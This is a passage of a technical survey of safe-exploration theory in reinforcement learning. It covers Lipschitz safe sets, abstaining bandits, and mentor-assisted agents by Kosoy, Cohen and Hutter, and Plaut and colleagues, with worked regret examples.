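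Bıyık and colleagues call a state safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to the initial safe set. The agent takes an action only if every outcome it has not ruled out is safe. The method uses no statistical estimates, so the guarantee holds with certainty if the constants are valid.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots that move along a line, one jumping through mud and one over hills. In the mud, a robot that acted at random got stuck after a few actions. The robots using the algorithm did not, but their efficiency depended on what they tried to learn. A robot that always chose the action with the largest expected growth in the safe region did well at first and then stalled. In the hills, it stayed within a narrow strip near one boundary from about the 220th action until the 2,000th, when the test ended. A robot did better when it chose the actions that most reduced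 its overall uncertainty about movements.

The amount of exploration the method needs grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. It never extrapolates beyond what L_s and L_a guarantee, so it has to explore the whole boundary of the safe region. A region 100 points wide has 2 boundary points in one dimension, about 400 in two, 59,000 in three and more than 100 billion in six. Bıyık and colleagues note that the guarantee would no longer hold with certainty if the environment were random or if the agent had to learn the constants as it went.

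*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems with partly unknown dynamics. It also starts from a known safe set, and it proves safety and full exploration, up to a tolerance. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) covers random environments with continuous states, where it has no separate Lipschitz step and relies on the Gaussian process's settings to approximate one.

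### Committing or abstaining

The agent that Liaw and Plaut study can abstain on any of its T rounds, for a reward of 0. It doesn't move between states, so it doesn't need to preserve a way back. Each input x is a point in n-dimensional space. The reward for committing to the existing policy, r(x, 1), is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, because disasters can be far larger than successes. For example, a medical program trained on common cases might face an unfamiliar patient.

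The origin represents the familiar situation, where committing has a positive reward, and distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity. The reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L. Each input is drawn independently from the same distribution, regardless of the agent's earlier actions, and the agent observes noisy rewards.

Regret compares the agent, round by round, with one that makes the better choice for every input.

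Their Theorem 4.1 shows why the agent has to look at the input before it experiments. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret. The function is r(x, 1) = 1 − L·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin, so the expected loss from the first commitment is at least L times the average distance, minus 1.

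The average distance can be infinite even though every possible distance is finite. Suppose the distance is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1/2 to the average. Most first commitments would do little harm, but the rare enormous losses make the expected loss infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first blind commitment doesn't help, nor does making it with some fixed probability. This result applies to standard bandit algorithms because they begin by trying each action at least once.

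Theorem 4.2 is the lower bound from the start of this account. Every input lies at distance T from the origin, so longer runs place the inputs further away, and both committing and permanently abstaining lead to linear regret. If the distribution stays fixed as T grows, the lower bound no longer applies, and Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret.

The algorithm fixes a trusted region, a ball around the origin with radius ln T, and divides it into small cubes of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)). For each input it then applies this rule:

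1. If the input lies outside the trusted region, abstain.
2. If it lies in a cube where (average reward so far) + (margin of error) + L·√n·w is below zero, abstain. The last term allows for differences in reward within the cube.
3. Otherwise commit, and update the cube's average with the new reward.

For a million rounds in one dimension, the radius is about 13.8 and the width is 0.01, which gives roughly 2,800 intervals.

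Inside the trusted region, the agent is optimistic. It commits until the evidence shows that committing is harmful, so it will make mistakes. The Lipschitz assumption limits the loss from each one. Since committing at the origin has a positive reward, committing at distance 13.8 cannot lose more than about 13.8·L points. That loss is trivial in a run of a million rounds if L is 1, but if L is 100,000, a single mistake near the edge could lose more points than the agent can earn in the whole run.

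The size of the trusted region depends only on the planned length of the run, so the region doesn't grow as the agent learns, unlike SafeMDP's safe set. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one cube could justify expanding the region around it, but they leave this to future work.

### How much regret the trusted region leaves

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

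(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·ν̄(ln T),

where σ describes the size of the noise and ν̄(ln T) is the probability that an input lies at least ln T from the origin.

The first term is the reward the agent loses while learning inside the trusted region. Narrower cubes give the agent more places to test, but wider cubes make it treat less similar inputs alike, so the width is chosen to balance the two. The second term is the reward the agent may forgo by abstaining outside the region. For any fixed distribution, ν̄(ln T) goes to zero as T grows, so the total is sublinear.

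The bound is informative only when it is below T, since an agent that always abstains never has regret above T. With L + σ² set to 1 and other constants left out, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about 10²⁰ in two. The theorem therefore shows that cautious learning is possible in principle, but it guarantees very little for runs of realistic length.

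The simulation results look better than the bound. Liaw and Plaut ran each setting ten times, with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm. They drew inputs from either a Gaussian distribution with variance 5, where extreme values are very rare, or a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common and the average distance is infinite.

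When the reward for committing was always 1, both learning algorithms did well. When it was r(x, 1) = 1 − |x|, committing gave a positive reward only within distance 1 of the origin. Lipschitz UCB1 still did well with Gaussian inputs because very distant inputs almost never occurred. With Cauchy inputs, which meet the condition of Theorem 4.1, its losses were enormous, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

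The two distributions also illustrate the second term of the bound. For a run of 500,000 rounds, the radius is about 13.1. Around 4 in a billion Gaussian inputs fall outside it, compared with nearly 5% of Cauchy inputs. The agent therefore abstains on about 24,000 Cauchy inputs without finding out whether it should have committed. Liaw and Plaut offer the simulations as illustrations, and four artificial one-dimensional settings can't show much more.

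Unlike methods that rely on slack, this approach doesn't need the worst possible loss to be bounded or the safe option to beat a limit by a known margin. However, the agent must know L, and its actions must not affect the inputs. A delivery robot breaks the second condition whenever it drives somewhere new. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, an agent in their model can recover from any particular loss, however large, if the run is long enough, which isn't true of entering Hell.

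### A safe bench in the two-door world

A safe option does not by itself make regret sublinear. If we add a bench in front of the doors in the two-door world, where the agent earns 0.5 for every step it sits, an agent that never leaves the bench is completely safe and earns T/2. The best policy goes straight to Heaven and earns T − 1, so the agent's regret is T/2 − 1, which is still linear in T.

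Sitting on the bench before choosing a door doesn't help, because it reveals nothing about the doors. An agent that sits for k steps and then picks a door at random earns 0.5k on the bench and, on average, half of the remaining T − k − 1 points, for a total of (T − 1)/2 whatever k is. No strategy averages more than T/2 over the two worlds, so every agent has expected regret of at least T/2 − 1 in one of them. Without the bench, the bound was (T − 1)/2, only half a point higher. The bench therefore removes the risk of Hell but barely changes the regret guarantee.

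In this example, a dial with settings from −5 to +5 replaces the doors. Setting 0 is the bench and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. In World A, each notch to the right adds 0.1 to the reward and each notch to the left subtracts 0.1. In World B, the directions are reversed. Any setting whose reward would be below 0.2 breaks the machine permanently. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, but it knows that the reward changes by at most 0.1 per notch.

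At setting 0 the agent's margin is 0.3, which certifies three notches in each direction as safe. It tries +1. In World A it receives 0.6, and the new margin of 0.4 certifies every setting up to +5, so it moves to +5 and earns 1 per step from then on. In World B it receives 0.4, so it goes left to −3, where it earns 0.8 and certifies the rest of that side, and then moves to −5. Its total regret is 0.4 points in World A and 0.8 in World B, however long the run. If a single notch could take the machine from 0.5 to breakdown, the first turn of the dial would be as dangerous as opening a door, and an agent that insisted on safety would have to stay at 0 and lose T/2.

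## Asking a mentor in small or Bayesian worlds

If any untried action could be fatal, the agent cannot learn safely by experiment, but it can learn from someone who already knows what is safe. This external help is the third category in Plaut and colleagues' classification. The earliest theorems about such help assume a world with finitely many states or an agent with a Bayesian prior over possible worlds.

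### Forms of help

The helper is usually a mentor, whom the agent can query at any step. In some models the mentor names the action they would take and the agent takes it, while in others the mentor takes over for one step and the agent watches.

In a roll-out, the agent instead specifies a policy and asks for a trial run of it, so the helper doesn't need to know which action is best.

A person could also watch the agent constantly and step in when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor might not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one so complicated that they would never stumble into it themselves. An agent that asks for help doesn't need the mentor to recognise the danger, because it relies on what the mentor would do.

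In the two-door world, asking the mentor once, before the first step, removes all regret. The mentor goes left in World A and right in World B, so the agent reaches Heaven in both. A roll-out also works, since a two-step trial run through the left door shows what is behind it.

### Why help alone is not enough

A mentor's time is limited, so theorists want the agent to ask for help less and less often. The agent then has the new problem of recognising when it needs help.

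Suppose a robot must pass 1,000 two-door forks in a row, each with its own hidden arrangement. If it asks at 990 of them and guesses at the other ten, it gets through unharmed with probability 1/1,024, because the 990 answers don't help with the other ten forks. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved more generally that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

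The agent therefore needs a reason to think that an answer in one situation applies to others. It could assume that similar situations call for similar actions, an assumption that also works with infinitely many states. The agents described below mainly assume that the true world belongs to a limited set of possible worlds, so each answer rules some of them out.

### Kosoy's delegating agent

Kosoy assumes finitely many states and actions and a known reward for each state. The agent starts with N hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it, and one of them is true.

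Under every hypothesis, the mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that enters a trap.
- The mentor takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε, where "optimal" means best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

The mentor can be mediocre. If ε is 0.05, the mentor might take the best action only 6% of the time, as long as their other actions do no permanent harm.

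The agent divides time into intervals of m steps, without any reset between them, and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. It adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true, using only actions that the mentor would then take with probability above ε. This is posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling.
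2. At each step, it checks the action that this policy recommends against every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under at least one, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.
3. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

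In the two-door world, suppose the agent samples World A and plans to go left. If World B were the true one, the mentor would never go left, so the agent delegates to the mentor, whose choice then shows which world is the true one.

The check works because the true hypothesis is normally among those remaining. If the mentor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, the real mentor might take it, and the real mentor never enters traps. The check can fail only if the agent has discarded the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1). For ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001, this bound is 0.9%. The agent discards unlikely hypotheses despite this risk because otherwise one with a probability of one in a billion could force it to keep asking.

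Delegations become rare because the agent learns from each one. When it delegates a planned action, the hypothesis it is following implies that the mentor takes that action with probability above ε, while another hypothesis implies that the mentor never does. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so the agent gains information of at least order ηε on average by observing the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), provided that ε is below 1/A, where A is the number of actions.

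### How regret and delegations scale

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy run from the start, scaled so that the most an agent can lose is 1. Averaged over the N hypotheses, regret is at most a constant times

ηN + t/m + √((1 − γ)·m·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·m·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η².

The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second is the loss from changing plans between intervals, where t measures how much loss a non-fatal error can cause and is closely related to the bias span. The third comes from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last comes from delegating to a mentor who may not act optimally.

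A lower threshold η reduces the first term but increases the last two. Longer intervals reduce the second term but also increase the last two. Kosoy balances them by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^¼ and m grow as (1 − γ)^(−¼), which makes all four terms shrink as (1 − γ)^¼. To convert this to ordinary reward points, divide by 1 − γ, which gives (1 − γ)^(−¾). The number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−¼). With all other factors left out, the scaling is:

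| Discount factor γ | Planning horizon | Scaled regret | Points lost | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.32 | 32 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.99999999 | 100 million steps | 0.01 | 1 million | 100 |

At γ = 0.9999, the agent loses about a tenth of the available reward and asks the mentor about ten times. Halving that loss requires a horizon 16 times as long.

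The omitted factors greatly affect the bound, especially the number of hypotheses, N. For a guarantee that holds in each of the N worlds and not only on average, the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5. With two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when the horizon exceeds about 1,100 steps for two hypotheses, 55 million for ten and 10²⁰ for a thousand.

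Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, object that Kosoy's theorem is not a no-regret guarantee because it doesn't imply that average regret per step goes to zero over time. This is correct for an agent with a fixed discount factor γ. Kosoy also notes that the agent's settings must match γ, so the same agent doesn't automatically improve over a longer horizon. But Plaut and colleagues' own algorithm takes the planned number of steps as an input, so the two guarantees differ less than the objection suggests. Both guarantees describe a family of agents, each set up for a particular horizon, whose relative loss shrinks as the horizon grows.

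### How the agent can surpass its mentor

An agent that delegates every step may not satisfy Kosoy's regret bound, because a safe mentor may earn very little. Suppose the agent faces ten harmless buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. A mentor who presses buttons at random meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1 but earns only 0.1 per step on average, as would an agent that always delegated to that mentor.

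Kosoy's agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe and calculates for itself which are best. Since the mentor might press any of the ten buttons, the agent treats them all as safe. It tries them without delegating and settles on the one that gives reward.

Kosoy's agent can take an action in a state if every remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor might take it there, even if the agent has never seen the action and has never asked the mentor in that state. One answer from the mentor can therefore settle many situations at once. Cohen and colleagues describe the rule as more restrictive than it is, saying that the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor do so there before.

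The rule depends on the mentor never making a fatal slip. Suppose a human mentor presses a fatal button by accident once in a million steps. The button can then pass the check, because the mentor "might" press it, and the agent may press it deliberately as soon as it follows a hypothesis under which the button looks attractive. Kosoy's theorem excludes such mentors, but with a real person the designer would have to define "never" with some tolerance for error.

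### Trial runs on request

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent request roll-outs, or trial runs, of policies it specifies, and its algorithm does so only when needed. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm keeps a measure called active regret to order √T over T steps, while the requested roll-outs contain only order log T steps in total. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps would have an active regret of 1,000 and about 14 roll-out steps. On a few small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than UCRL and R-Max, another optimistic algorithm.

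Plaut and colleagues point out that the √T regret bound also depends on a parameter γ\*, which is unrelated to the discount factor and roughly measures how much damage an action can do. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a single action can do the most damage. If γ\* is fixed and small, √T describes the regret well. Across all multichain MDPs, however, γ\* can be so large that the bound becomes linear in T and guarantees nothing.

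Maillard and colleagues call the extra information a weak mechanism, and it is weak in that the helper doesn't have to know the right action. But someone must be able to run a possibly disastrous policy without suffering the disaster, which requires something like a simulator.

### Mentee and expected information gain

Unlike the agents of Kosoy and of Maillard and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, is designed for worlds in which no situation ever recurs. Cohen and colleagues had proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, so they designed Mentee to give up asymptotic optimality and aim only to do as well as its mentor.

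Mentee has a prior over all computable environments and another over possible mentor policies, which must include the mentor's real one. Both priors have finite entropy, so it lacks only a finite amount of information. At each step, Mentee either defers to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs.

Mentee decides when to defer to the mentor using nearly the same formula that the strongly optimal agent Inq uses to decide when to explore. For each length m, it calculates how much it would learn, on average, if the mentor were in control for m steps. Like Inq, it caps the contribution of each stretch at 1/(m²(m + 1)) and counts stretches that could have begun on earlier steps. Unlike Inq, which carries out the most informative plan itself, Mentee lets the mentor choose the actions.

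Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded planning horizon, both with probability 1:

- The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
- In the limit, the value of Mentee's policy is at least that of the mentor's.

The first result holds because Mentee, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward it would get by following the mentor. It can also predict the reward from its own policy, because it constantly observes the results. If its own policy earned less, Mentee would detect the difference and change its policy.

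The second result compares the two policies from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues note that this standard also doesn't penalize past errors.

Mentee is safe only while exploring, and only if its mentor is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. This can easily happen on the first step of the two-door world, where there are no earlier stretches to count and the caps for all lengths m add up to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.64. Mentee therefore chooses a door itself at least 35% of the time, however much it expects to learn. If it considers the two worlds equally likely, its chance of entering Hell is nearly 18%, even though the mentor is available and knows which door to choose.

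### What the Mentee experiment tested

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

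Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, and more than Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp, another agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps, and these deferrals continued to reduce its reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser it had already found.

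The experiment shows that an agent can use a careful but aimless mentor to avoid traps and still outperform that mentor. It is weaker evidence for the deferral rule itself, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew the traps, and almost any sensible use of that mentor might have beaten the other agents. A comparison with an agent that deferred on a random 7% of steps would have separated the effect of the rule from the effect of having a mentor.

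### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that would also be safe when acting on its own. Their agent also has a prior over worlds and mentor policies, but it plans for the worst case. It lists the possible worlds from most to least probable until the list covers more than a fraction β of its belief. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward across the listed worlds, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

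To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the mentor's value in that world. It asks if this value exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.9, the pessimistic value is 0.3 and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.3. It always asks if its pessimistic value is zero, because every option might then be disastrous.

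Suppose the agent gives World A a probability of 0.99 and World B 0.01. With β = 0.95, its list contains only World A, so it goes left without asking and enters Hell if it is actually in World B. With β = 0.995, the list contains both worlds. Each door then has a worst case of zero, so the agent asks.

Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor from its current situation, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety theorem about unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. Then, with probability at least

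1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)),

the following holds at every step t: if E has not happened before step t, it doesn't happen at step t either, unless the mentor chose the action at that step. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The constant c_E compares this with the prior probability of an imagined world, which is identical to the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

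The proof works because no observation can distinguish the imagined world from the true one until E happens. Until then, the imagined world never loses probability relative to the true one, so it stays on the agent's list if β is high enough. Any action that would cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or asks the mentor. In the destruction theorem, by contrast, the imagined world rewards one more attempt, which forces the agent to try it.

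The designers don't have to describe E or even recognise it; they only need to trust the mentor not to cause it. But the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The product c_E·w(μ) is the prior probability of the imagined world. If that is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 for a 99% guarantee, and at β = 0.99 the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which raises the probability of the true world but can't raise c_E for an event the mentor never causes.

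The theorem applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves the first delivery to a new street to its mentor, just as it does the first collision. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

### When the mentor takes the last step

A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor instead of just copying it. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. They prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half for every value of β, so its average reward is higher than the mentor's 0.75.

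The same example reveals a gap in the safety guarantee. Suppose an observer records the choices. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% certain that the coin is biased. With the agent, the observer reaches that certainty with probability 1. Yet for β close to 1, the theorem implies that the agent almost certainly doesn't choose the action that first makes the observer 99% certain. The mentor must choose it, by picking heads on one of the steps when the agent asks.

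The theorem thus concerns only who takes the last step before a catastrophe. An agent could help cause a gradual change, such as the slow wear of a bridge, and leave the mentor to make the ordinary crossing that breaks it. Trusting the mentor not to cause a catastrophe therefore means trusting them even in situations that the agent has created, which the mentor might never have reached alone.

### What each agent demands

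| Agent | Demands on the helper | Demands on the prior | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε | N hypotheses, one of which is true of both world and mentor | Low regret against the best policy from the start |
| Maillard and colleagues | Can run any policy the agent specifies | None | Regret of order √T if γ\* is small |
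| Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | None for the theorems, but must be safe for exploration to be safe | Finite entropy, and includes the true world and mentor policy | Eventually at least the mentor's level from the current situation |
| Pessimistic agent, by Cohen and Hutter | None for performance, but must not cause the catastrophe | A countable set that includes the true world, the mentor policy and the imagined worlds | The same, and probably no unprecedented event through the agent's own action |

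Kosoy assumes the most about the mentor and gets the strongest performance guarantee. The agent can approach the best possible reward because the actions the mentor habitually takes are assumed to include an optimal one. Mentee and the pessimistic agent can use any mentor their priors allow for, but their guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so a poor mentor makes the guarantees weak. Both agents may outperform the mentor, as the grid experiment and the coin example show, but the theorems don't establish by how much.

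### Intractable calculations and missing worlds

Three of the four agents need exact Bayesian inference, which Plaut and colleagues call intractable without strong assumptions. Kosoy's finite list of worlds makes each update simple, but realistic lists are enormous. A map of 100 cells, each with or without a trap, allows about 10³⁰ worlds. The agent would have to update the probability of every one, and Kosoy's regret bound would be meaningless for any conceivable horizon.

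Structure can make a large set of possible mentor policies manageable. In the grid experiment, Mentee considered 15¹⁰⁰ policies, because in each of the 100 cells the mentor might choose among any of the 15 non-empty subsets of four directions. Mentee handled them by treating each cell separately. This works only if the mentor's behavior in one cell carries no information about its behavior in the others, so Mentee can't apply answers from one cell to another. Mentee's planning was also approximate, looking six steps ahead and sampling possible futures instead of considering all of them.

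Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only for very simple sets of worlds, and they hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour. The safety theorem makes this difficult, because it depends on the agent keeping improbable worlds on its list. An approximate version that represents its beliefs with 1,000 randomly drawn worlds would miss a one-in-a-million world about 99.9% of the time. The imagined world that should deter the agent from a catastrophe may be that improbable.

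The true world may also be missing from the prior. Suppose that under all of Kosoy's N hypotheses the mentor would turn right at a certain junction, but the mentor actually always turns left because the road to the right has collapsed. The agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree, so turning right passes its check and it does so without asking, even though one answer from the mentor could have corrected the error.

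Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by using a set that includes every world whose probabilities a program can approximate. They consider the assumption harmless for a set that large. Their argument is reasonable, but such a large set makes the first problem as severe as possible, because nobody can compute the resulting beliefs. A designer who shrinks the set to make the calculation feasible has to choose which worlds to leave out, and a wrong choice removes the protection without giving the agent any sign that it should ask the mentor.

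## Asking a mentor and relying on similarity between situations

A designer who cannot list all the possible worlds can instead assume that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues make this assumption in two papers. Their 2024 paper, which appeared at ICML in 2025, bounds only the chance of catastrophe. Their 2026 paper extends the result to reward in multichain MDPs.

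### Worlds in which no state recurs

Kosoy assumes finitely many states, as do Maillard and colleagues, so over a long enough run their agents could ask for help in every state. A robot with a camera can't do this. If the camera has 10,000 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, and the robot will almost certainly never see the same image twice. If it trusted an answer only in the exact state where the mentor gave it, it would have to keep asking forever.

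The designer could group similar images and treat each group as one state, but this helps only if the same answer is right for every image in the group. With or without grouping, the robot's method requires an assumption about similar states.

### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues represent each state s as a point in n-dimensional space. Let π^m(s) be the action the mentor would take in s, and let μ_t(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on step t if the agent takes action a in s, given no earlier catastrophe. Local generalization is the assumption that there is a constant L such that, for all states s and s′ and every step t,

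|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. Both terms on the left are about state s. In the first, the agent does what the mentor would do there, and in the second it copies what the mentor would do in s′.

For example, if a doctor says it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, copying the answer adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

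Unlike local generalization, the Lipschitz condition used for exploring outward from a safe region compares the same action in two states. That condition fails at a sheer drop, but local generalization can still hold there. If the mentor would reverse at every point near the edge, an agent that copies the mentor's action from one of those points to another still does what the mentor would do.

The condition restricts where the mentor's action can change. If the mentor drives forward up to the 8-metre mark and reverses beyond it, both actions must be almost equally safe near that mark. If only the left turn is survivable at one fork and only the right turn at another, the two forks must be at least 1/L apart.

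If the mentor always takes the safest action, the Lipschitz condition implies local generalization with constant 2L. The proof moves from s to s′, switches from π^m(s′) to π^m(s) there, and moves back:

μ(s, π^m(s′)) ≥ μ(s′, π^m(s′)) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ μ(s′, π^m(s)) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ μ(s, π^m(s)) − 2L‖s − s′‖.

The middle inequality holds because π^m(s′) is the safest action in s′. It can fail if the mentor doesn't always choose the safest action. Suppose the mentor swerves dangerously at one point on the road and drives normally a centimetre further on. Copying the swerve at the second point is dangerous, even though the danger of each action changes gradually along the road.

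### Subconstant regret

The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the μ_t(s_t, a_t). In the published version of the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues take logarithms and define regret as

E[log(product of μ_t(s_t, π^m(s_t))) − log(product of μ_t(s_t, a_t))].

The logarithm makes the standard stricter. Suppose the mentor would survive a long run with probability 0.001 and the agent with probability 0.000001. The difference between these probabilities is below 0.001, so the agent looks almost as safe as the mentor. The difference between their logarithms is 6.9, because the agent is a thousand times less likely to survive.

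The goal is still subconstant regret, but the logarithmic version also requires the mentor's payoffs to stay above a positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should build the application if no such mentor exists.

The agent never observes the payoffs. It could see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely one was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

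### Why a rarely consulted mentor is not enough

Local generalization alone does not make it safe to query the mentor rarely. By Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper, any algorithm that makes at most Q queries on average has worst-case regret at least of order L·√(T/(Q + 1)). This bound grows without limit as T increases whenever Q is sublinear in T.

The proof uses a very simple world. On each step, the agent sees a random number x between 0 and 1 and chooses between two actions, which have no influence on later inputs. The interval from 0 to 1 consists of f(T) equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which action is right. The right action is perfectly safe, and the wrong one has payoff

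1 − L·(1/(2f(T)) − |x − m|),

where m is the midpoint of the section. A wrong guess therefore costs L/(2f(T)) at the midpoint, nothing at the borders, and L/(4f(T)) on average. Because both actions are safe at the borders, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section then reveals nothing about the others, and in sections where the agent has never asked, it guesses wrong about half the time.

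The number of sections determines how much damage the guesses do. If f(T) = T, each mistake is very cheap. Even an agent that made the worst possible mistake on every step would survive with probability

(1 − L/(2T))^T ≈ e^(−L/2),

which is 61% for L = 1. An agent that is wrong half the time at the average cost survives with probability of about e^(−L/8), or 88%. Neither figure falls as T grows, so this choice of f does not prove that catastrophe becomes certain.

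With very few sections, each mistake would cost more, but the agent could ask once in every section and make no more mistakes. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a number in between, f(T) = √(QT). There are then many more sections than queries, and many more steps than sections. The agent guesses on almost every step, and its chance of survival is about e^(−LT/(8f(T))). For L = 1 and an agent that asks T^(2/3) times, this gives:

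| Steps | Queries | Sections | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 29% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 2% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 4 in a million |

The mentor in this world never causes a catastrophe, but any agent whose query rate goes to zero is almost certain to cause one in a long enough run.

### How hard the mentor is to predict

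The agent in this example fails because the mentor's policy could be any assignment of actions to sections, so the agent cannot infer the mentor's action in a section where it has not asked. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of simplicity.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. For example, a threshold policy for a robot on a road turns left before some point and right after it. At any single position, some threshold policies turn left and others turn right, but none turns right at one position and left at a later one, so the class of threshold policies has VC dimension 1. In the construction above, the VC dimension is f(T), which grows without limit.

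The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best deterministic learner. The adversary picks each state after seeing the learner's earlier answers, and reveals the correct action after each answer. The correct actions must always fit at least one policy in the class. The dimension is infinite for threshold policies, because the adversary can pick the middle of the interval that might still contain the threshold, tell the learner that its answer was wrong, and repeat this in the remaining half without limit.

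That attack requires the adversary to choose states with unlimited precision. A σ-smooth adversary chooses only a probability distribution over states, and can't give any set of states more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed baseline distribution. If the baseline is uniform and σ is 0.01, a stretch covering a thousandth of the road gets a probability of at most 10%. The stretch the adversary needs is about that short after ten halvings, so the state will rarely fall in it. A finite VC dimension is then enough for learning, whereas the standard theory requires a finite Littlestone dimension against an unrestricted adversary.

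Plaut and colleagues also prove that a simple policy class is not enough without local generalization. For example, a mentor might always turn right except on one short, unknown stretch of road where turning right is fatal. Policies of this kind have a VC dimension of only 2, but an agent that rarely asks will almost certainly drive onto the stretch before it has asked there. Local generalization rules out this example because it implies that wrong turns on a very short stretch are almost harmless.

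### Asking in unfamiliar states and at random

The algorithm in the 2026 paper combines an ordinary learning method with a test of familiarity. In its concrete form for two actions, the agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the known class, and gives them equal weight. It then does the following on each step:

1. It proposes an action by weighted lottery. If the candidates that choose left have 70% of the weight, it proposes left with probability 0.7.
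2. It finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that state is more than ε away, or no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and records the state and the answer.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. With probability k/T, whether or not the state is familiar, it uses the mentor's answer to update the weights, asking for one if it hasn't already. Every candidate that disagreed with the mentor has its weight multiplied by 1/e, or about 0.37, before the agent rescales the weights.

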